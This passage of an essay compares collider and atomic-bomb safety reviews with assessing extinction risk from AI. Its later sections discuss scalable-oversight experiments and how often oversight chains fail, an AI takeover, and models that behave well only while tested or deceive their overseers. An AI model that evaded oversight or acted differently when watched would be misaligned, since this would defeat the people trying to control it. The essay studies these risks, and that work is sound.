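Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* in October 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, because a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of death is about an American's annual risk from sharks, which few people worry about. But if 6 billion people each ran that risk separately, about 120 of them would die, and it would not be absurd to count them. Kent answers that every risk analysis has to weigh how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is. To reject the multiplication, De Rújula would have to explain why killing everyone at once is less bad, per person, than killing people separately.

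A better reply would be that the bounds are too unreliable to multiply by anything, since nobody knew how to put a probability on the existence of stable, negatively charged strange matter. Kent partly agrees, because he doubts that the bounds mean much unless someone can say how far to trust the assumptions behind them. But he also notes that John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, had presented the bounds in a public statement in 1999. The laboratory could not reasonably use the bounds to reassure the public and then dismiss them as meaningless when a critic multiplied them.

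Another objection, which Kent calls partly fair, is that he counts the expected harm from the research and ignores its benefits. This does not affect the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would reject RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. It does count against the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, although research could also do unforeseen harm. The objection seems even stronger against the 10⁻²² limit, since anyone who counts future lives as a possible loss should also count them as a possible gain. Kent still replies that benefits can make a risk worth taking but cannot make it negligible, as the physicists had called it.

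People involved in policy at both laboratories also discussed a comparison with asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so humanity already faces a natural extinction risk of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Perhaps an artificial risk smaller than that is acceptable. *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001) defends a cautious version of this argument. Calogero, a physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, would want the artificial risk to be perhaps 10,000 times smaller than the natural one, or less than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

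Kent replies that an existing danger does not justify adding another. Everyone now alive will very probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with natural ones. He adds that asteroid impacts are not entirely unavoidable, since scientists were already considering ways to deflect asteroids. He admits that many thoughtful people find the comparison with natural risks reasonable.

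Even if they are right, the supernova bound is still too high. It is 2,000 times Calogero's limit and at best equal to the natural risk. Calogero also meant his limit only for large undertakings. If each of 6 billion people did something with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of ending the world, the combined risk would be 0.6 percent per year, and humanity would probably not last many centuries.

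A later objection concerns dangers that nobody can name. A *Huffington Post* article treated a lack of evidence as a reason to shut down the LHC. Crease (2016), in the *Physics World* column *Unknown unknowns*, calls this reasoning a fallacy. He distinguishes probabilities based on sound principles and observed frequencies, such as lottery odds, from subjective ones based on untested assumptions, and he thinks it would be folly to act on the subjective kind.

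Crease's complaint is fair against vague alarm, and it has some force against Bostrom's worry about undiscovered disasters. It has much less force against Kent, who discusses a specific mechanism and takes his numbers from the physicists defending the experiment. If, by Crease's rule, untested assumptions cannot support a fear, it is also hard to see how they could support a risk bound of 2×10⁻⁸.

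### When the safety argument is wrong

The bounds discussed so far are too high even if the reasoning behind them is correct. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) questions that reasoning, playing devil's advocate and looking for ways the bounds could fail. Scientists normally ignore an idea that has a 1 percent chance of being right, because they would get nothing done otherwise. But in an argument meant to exclude a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high". Nobody can trust a bound of 2×10⁻⁸ unless they are at least that confident in every assumption it needs.

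One loophole is the short-lived strangelet, which could destroy the Earth if RHIC made it but would decay in space before a star swept it up. Kent thinks any lifetime between about a millionth of a second and a million years would invalidate the supernova bound. He and Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the public scare, both wrote to the Brookhaven reviewers about strangelet lifetimes, and the reviewers concede the point in their revised review. But they estimate that even a ten-millionth of a second is near the upper limit for a strangelet's life, and that longer-lived ones would be heavier and much harder to make.

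The lunar bounds have a different weakness, their use of iron as a substitute for gold. The reviewers said that only a "bizarre" distribution of strangelet speeds could defeat these bounds, but Kent replied that they could fail without any special assumption about speed if gold behaves differently from iron. The lunar collisions most like RHIC's, between two very heavy nuclei, are too rare to give any bound.

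Calogero suggests how such a difference could arise. Strangelets might be stable only above a mass of about 300 protons. Two gold nuclei contain 394 protons and neutrons, gold and iron contain 253, and two iron nuclei contain 112, so only a gold-gold collision could make a stable one. The reviewers did not find it credible that a collision could make a dangerous strangelet much heavier than 20 protons, and RHIC's later copper collisions, which resembled its gold ones, are also evidence against a sharp difference. Both loopholes look unlikely, but the supernova bound is justified only if their probability is below about one in 50 million.

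In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into a general formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X if A is true, written P(X|A). What people need to know is P(X), which also includes the case where the argument is unsound (¬A):

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

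Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Doubt about the argument could move the estimate either way, but because the reported risk is so close to zero, any large change must be an increase.

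Ord and colleagues do not consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw pessimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also count around 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, vastly higher than its estimate of the risk.

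Ord and colleagues then apply the formula to the LHC. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15 percent. With Kent's guess of about ten acceptable deaths, the limit would be a hundred times lower. They think it overly bold to assume even the 0.15 percent limit is met without a substantive argument, and they conclude that the LHC safety report should not be the final word.

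The weak point is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is, yet the answer depends on it. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. The Brookhaven reviewers similarly say that the assumptions that would defeat their cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. The flaw that Ord and colleagues use as their main example, the neglected selection effect, weakened the bound on vacuum decay by a factor of only about twelve. So a value of P(X|¬A) far below 0.15 percent may be reasonable for colliders. But someone has to argue for that value, because a calculation that assumes its own correctness cannot justify it.

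Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out ordinary actions like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that they won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders differ because physicists had described specific mechanisms for catastrophe.

Independent arguments are the best remedy. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC's black hole analysis is a good example, because the argument from electric charge is needed only if black holes fail to evaporate, and the argument from white dwarfs only if the black holes also lose their charge. The benefit shrinks if the arguments share an assumption. Kent warns that the cosmic-ray bounds are not independent of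 the theory of strangelets, because they rely on some of it.

Multiplying the risk estimates from two arguments, as an eminent colleague of Calogero's proposed, is also a mistake. Calogero imagines a box that holds one black ball and one white ball. Theory and past draws both give a one-half chance of drawing black, but the chance is still one-half, not one-quarter.

### What Kent asked for

Kent wanted people to agree on a limit on acceptable risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, so that nobody could pick the limit to fit the result. He doubted they would settle on a single number, but he thought even a range of carefully argued opinions would help.

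Kent also wanted the research done well in advance. Brookhaven's committee finished its work in about two months, with the collider almost ready to start. Kent thought that with more time, further theoretical work and perhaps a cautious program of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a good deal. Calogero adds that safety studies need funding before a laboratory has spent so much on the machine that canceling it becomes almost unthinkable. He would be disturbed if these studies received less than a few percent of what the experiment cost.

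Kent's demand for experts with no stake in the experiment is harder to meet, because the people who understand the physics best often most want to see the results. Even experts at a rival laboratory may have a stake. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, whose theorists nevertheless found RHIC safe, but CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion collisions. Kent himself thanks CERN for financial support.

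Calogero's last proposal depends less on finding neutral people. A blue team would argue that the experiment is safe, a red team would try to refute that argument, and the two would compare their findings and debate the differences. As he understands it, nuclear power plants already go through something similar, where the company planning the plant organizes the blue team and the authority that has to approve it organizes the red team. RHIC had no official red team, and Kent volunteered for that role by writing his paper on the problems with the bounds.

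## Whether collider reviews are a model for assessing AI risk

Kent's questions about colliders, how small the risk must be and who should check the calculations, apply to any work that might kill everyone. Some people think AI developers should answer them as physicists did. Others think the comparison fails because nobody understands advanced AI well enough to calculate the risk. Skeptics see AI as one more doomsday scare. All three groups can find support in an episode that took place more than fifty years before the RHIC debate.

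### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for some nuclei to fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The two men concluded, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), that only further experiments could rule out such a fire.

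Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon estimated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in very hot air give off x-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, and the fire goes out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

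Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic calculation the three men assumed that every direct hit caused a reaction. The safety factor still stayed above 1, with a minimum of about 1.6 at tens of billions of degrees, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). No bomb they were contemplating could have made the air that hot, but they found the margin a little uncomfortable. They also admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for more research.

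Other physicists did that research. Gregory Breit's group redid the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. Measurements at an accelerator built at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. By the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory could say that a runaway reaction would need oceans with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb vastly larger than any ever built.

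This is an attractive model for AI because the physicists assumed the worst where they lacked data, admitted what might be wrong and checked again as bombs became more powerful. The timing is a weaker precedent, because the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, a year before the report. Bethe insisted that earlier calculations had already settled the question, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measured reaction rates nobody could yet call ignition impossible.

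### Three in a million

The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. He told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies his limit by the 1945 population of about 2.3 billion, which gives roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

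Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. In 2000 he asked Bethe through an intermediary. Bethe thought the number far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976 Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. But Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and, as far as Kent knew, never corrected it.

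Bethe may have become more certain over the years. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the doubts of 1945.

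The best-known limit on extinction risk is a secondhand number that probably nobody calculated. Horgan misquotes it as one in three million, which is nine times too low, and a 2025 paper on AI gives a figure ten times too high.

### A Compton constant for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. One colleague, Max Tegmark, had worked with Bostrom on collider risk twenty years earlier. Engels and colleagues believe that Compton's estimate led him to support the Trinity test, and that better estimates for AI would similarly influence policy. They also note that other dangerous industries already have numerical standards. The United States, for example, limits the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to one in 10,000 per year.

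Engels and colleagues studied a plan for controlling superintelligence in steps. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still once it is trusted. They tested AI models against each other in four simple games and used the results to estimate how often the whole chain of oversight would succeed. The estimates ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 percent when the final AI was 400 points stronger than the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale, where a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. The highest estimate is less encouraging than it looks, because it comes from a debate game in which a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

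Engels and colleagues do not offer these figures as the Compton constant, and want to repeat the exercise in more realistic settings first. Even then, the result would be an extrapolation from tests on weaker systems, whereas the collider bounds came from collisions that had already happened in nature. It would still be useful to know that a leading plan for oversight fails about half the time or more in simple games. A safety argument that relied on the plan would have to explain why it would work better in practice.

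### Candor and reliability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work Bostrom had cited on superintelligence, compared the 1946 Los Alamos report with the Brookhaven review in a 2008 essay. As *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* summarizes it, he saw the Los Alamos report as a genuine discussion of risk and the Brookhaven review as public relations. He thought that scientists could no longer admit to any uncertain danger without threatening their funding. He concluded that an honest assessment would require the government to classify the whole project and keep the report from the public for fifty years.

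Yudkowsky has a point about incentives, since Brookhaven's director had announced his committee's conclusion in advance. But secrecy would have kept Kent from finding the mistakes in the Brookhaven review. Secrecy also hindered the atmospheric work. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told the Oak Ridge experimenters why their nitrogen measurements mattered, so the people who knew the data best could not easily criticize its use.

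Another proposal would keep assessments public and let outsiders challenge them. Arvidsson's doctoral thesis in law, *Safeguarding the Far Future* (2023), uses the LHC dispute as a guide to how the law could handle existential risks. Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries. Judges could hardly follow the physics without relying on the experts they were supposed to check, and they might have to dismiss a danger as speculative if nobody could give its probability.

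Arvidsson would therefore have the reviewer ask whether the risk assessment is reliable, without estimating the risk or choosing between rival theories. The reviewer would look for bias or neglect among the scientists and their organization, and for flawed information or gaps in their knowledge. A court or an international agency could do the review.

The approach suits AI because it does not need a probability of disaster, which nobody can calculate. It would also have caught the problem with Compton's figure, which had no visible calculation behind it. But any honest assessment of superintelligence would currently have large gaps, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about them. A strict reviewer might reject every assessment, while a lenient one would have to decide which gaps were tolerable, and that depends partly on how likely a disaster is.

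### Where the comparison breaks down

AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction. The theory of intelligence is much weaker than nuclear physics, and nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans, so estimates vary widely. Two researchers who call themselves optimists put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent, while Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These estimates are judgments, and nobody can check them the way Kent checked the calculations about the Moon.

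AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays. People have used earlier models on a huge scale without a global catastrophe, but that record is evidence about systems of similar ability, and the next model is supposed to be more capable. Physicists had a milder version of this problem when the supernova argument became much weaker at LHC energies. They could still look for rarer natural collisions at the higher energy, whereas there is no natural record of superhuman AIs. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight tended to fail more often as the overseen AI became stronger.

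A model might also behave well only while people are testing it. Physicists assessing collider risks did not face this problem, because strangelets would not try to avoid detection. Researchers in a field called AI control design safeguards that are meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them.

A single AI developer also has less control over the overall risk than a collider laboratory does. Brookhaven could have delayed RHIC without worrying that a less careful laboratory would start the same experiment the next month. AI companies compete, and each new system may add another risk. According to a formula from Engels and colleagues, if each attempt to control a new system fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, that chance drops below half after 69 attempts. Even if a developer were fairly careful every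 time, humanity could still lose control, particularly if several developers were taking the same risk.

The potential benefits are larger too. RHIC was expected to provide knowledge about the early universe. Bostrom hoped that superintelligence would help humanity survive other dangers, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of up to 2 percent in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 percent risk would mean around 160 million expected deaths. The objection that Kent ignored the benefits of research is therefore stronger for AI than for RHIC.

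A closer precedent may be the debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Biologists feared that combining genes from different organisms might create a dangerous germ, but they had no theory or data good enough to estimate the risk. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments, and the scientists complied. Scientists at a conference the next year agreed on strict rules, which regulators relaxed as the work proved mostly safe. Berg later said that the committee had overestimated the risks but had been right to be cautious without data. An open letter in 2023 called for a similar pause in the most advanced AI work, but no pause followed. A gradual approach also depends on small mistakes coming before fatal ones, and with Bostrom's badly programmed superintelligence, the first mistake might be fatal.

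### Two illustrative sums

Kent's method still shows how demanding a collider-style standard would be for AI. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected deaths are

0.01 × 8.2×10⁹ = 82 million.

To keep expected deaths below one, the risk would have to be less than

1 ÷ (8.2×10⁹) ≈ 1.2×10⁻¹⁰.

Nobody has a method that could establish a figure like that for a superintelligent AI. A much looser limit of 1,000 expected deaths would still require the risk to be no more than about one in eight million. Someone who wants to build superintelligence anyway has to argue that the benefits justify a far larger risk than people accepted from colliders, or that the real risk is tiny for reasons nobody can yet quantify.

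The other sum concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imagine that a developer's safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. Suppose that the case has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound the chance of disaster is 1 percent. These numbers are also only illustrations. By the formula for argument failure that Ord and colleagues proposed for colliders, the risk is

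(10⁻⁶ × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 10⁻³.

The safety case therefore supports a risk estimate of only about one in a thousand, although its own figure is one in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the case is wrong. Halving that chance would roughly halve the risk, while improving the case's own figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

If a collider safety argument is wrong, the chance of disaster could still reasonably be tiny. An AI safety case may be different. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed structure for arguing that control techniques make it safe to deploy a powerful AI that might be misaligned, meaning it might have goals its developers did not intend. Such an argument starts from the premise that the system could be dangerous. If the argument about the safeguards is wrong,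 people may have no other protection, so it would be hard to justify an extremely small estimate of the remaining risk.

### The case for dismissing the fears

Skeptics can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Nuclear weapons did not ignite the atmosphere, RHIC did not destroy the Earth, and recombinant DNA did not cause a plague. Each fear began with a plausible-sounding mechanism that could not immediately be ruled out. Bethe was still answering questions about atmospheric ignition half a century later. In 1976 he complained that there were already many good reasons to oppose nuclear war without adding one that "simply is not true". A skeptic could say the same about AI, which already has plenty of ordinary harms.

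*Red teaming existential risk from AI* warns that a large number of worried experts is no substitute for rigorous evidence, since experts share the same human biases. It recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence, and argues that the focus on extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is less dismissive. It argues that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because AI companies are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity. But it says developers will eventually have to deal with the existential risk if they want to build superintelligence.

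The argument about evidence is partly right. Agreement among experts would not have made Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere true, and he was as much an insider as anyone. But physicists dismissed that fear after calculating how fast air would gain and lose energy. They dismissed the danger from strangelets because of a well-tested theory and billions of years of natural collisions without disaster. Skeptics about AI risk have no comparable calculation, theory or record. They can show that the case for disaster is speculative, but that leaves the risk unknown rather than showing that it is small.

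The record of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on predictions of extinction that were false. This is the same selection effect that came up in the collider debate. The recombinant DNA scare largely avoids it, since an epidemic could have killed many people and left others to record it. But the fact that one technology turned out to be harmless is little evidence that another will.

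The Brookings argument depends on AI systems staying well short of dangerous abilities, which is a poor assumption to rely on for long. By October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* was examining how humans could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI produces when it does AI research. If safety research takes years, it needs to start before the danger is close.

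### Kent's demands applied to AI

AI has no agreed limit on risk of the kind Kent wanted. AI Impacts found many estimates of the extinction risk from AI but few attempts to set a limit on it, and Aaronson's 2 percent was one person's opinion. Leading developers have published safety thresholds, but these mostly concern what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it then needs. These thresholds are useful because developers can test for them, but they don't establish how likely the safeguards are to fail or what chance of failure would be too high.

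AI research does even worse on Kent's demand that safety work be done well in advance. Brookhaven had its safety review before the first collision. AI developers already use some control techniques on working agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case based on them. It also notes that these techniques do not show when the risk from automated research has become excessive and the work should stop. It found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI with limited human effort) in its production systems.

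Experts with no stake in the result are hard to find in both fields. Many of the people who warn about AI have worked for the companies building it, which gives them knowledge but also loyalties and sometimes grievances. Academics are more independent but have less access to the models. Engels and colleagues would have liked to train models to deceive their overseers over time, which would have been a more realistic test. Many of the models they studied belonged to companies that did not allow this, so they could not do it across all of them and instead instructed the models to play the part. Kent, by contrast, could look for flaws in the RHIC safety argument without asking Brookhaven for anything, because the theory and the astronomical data were public.
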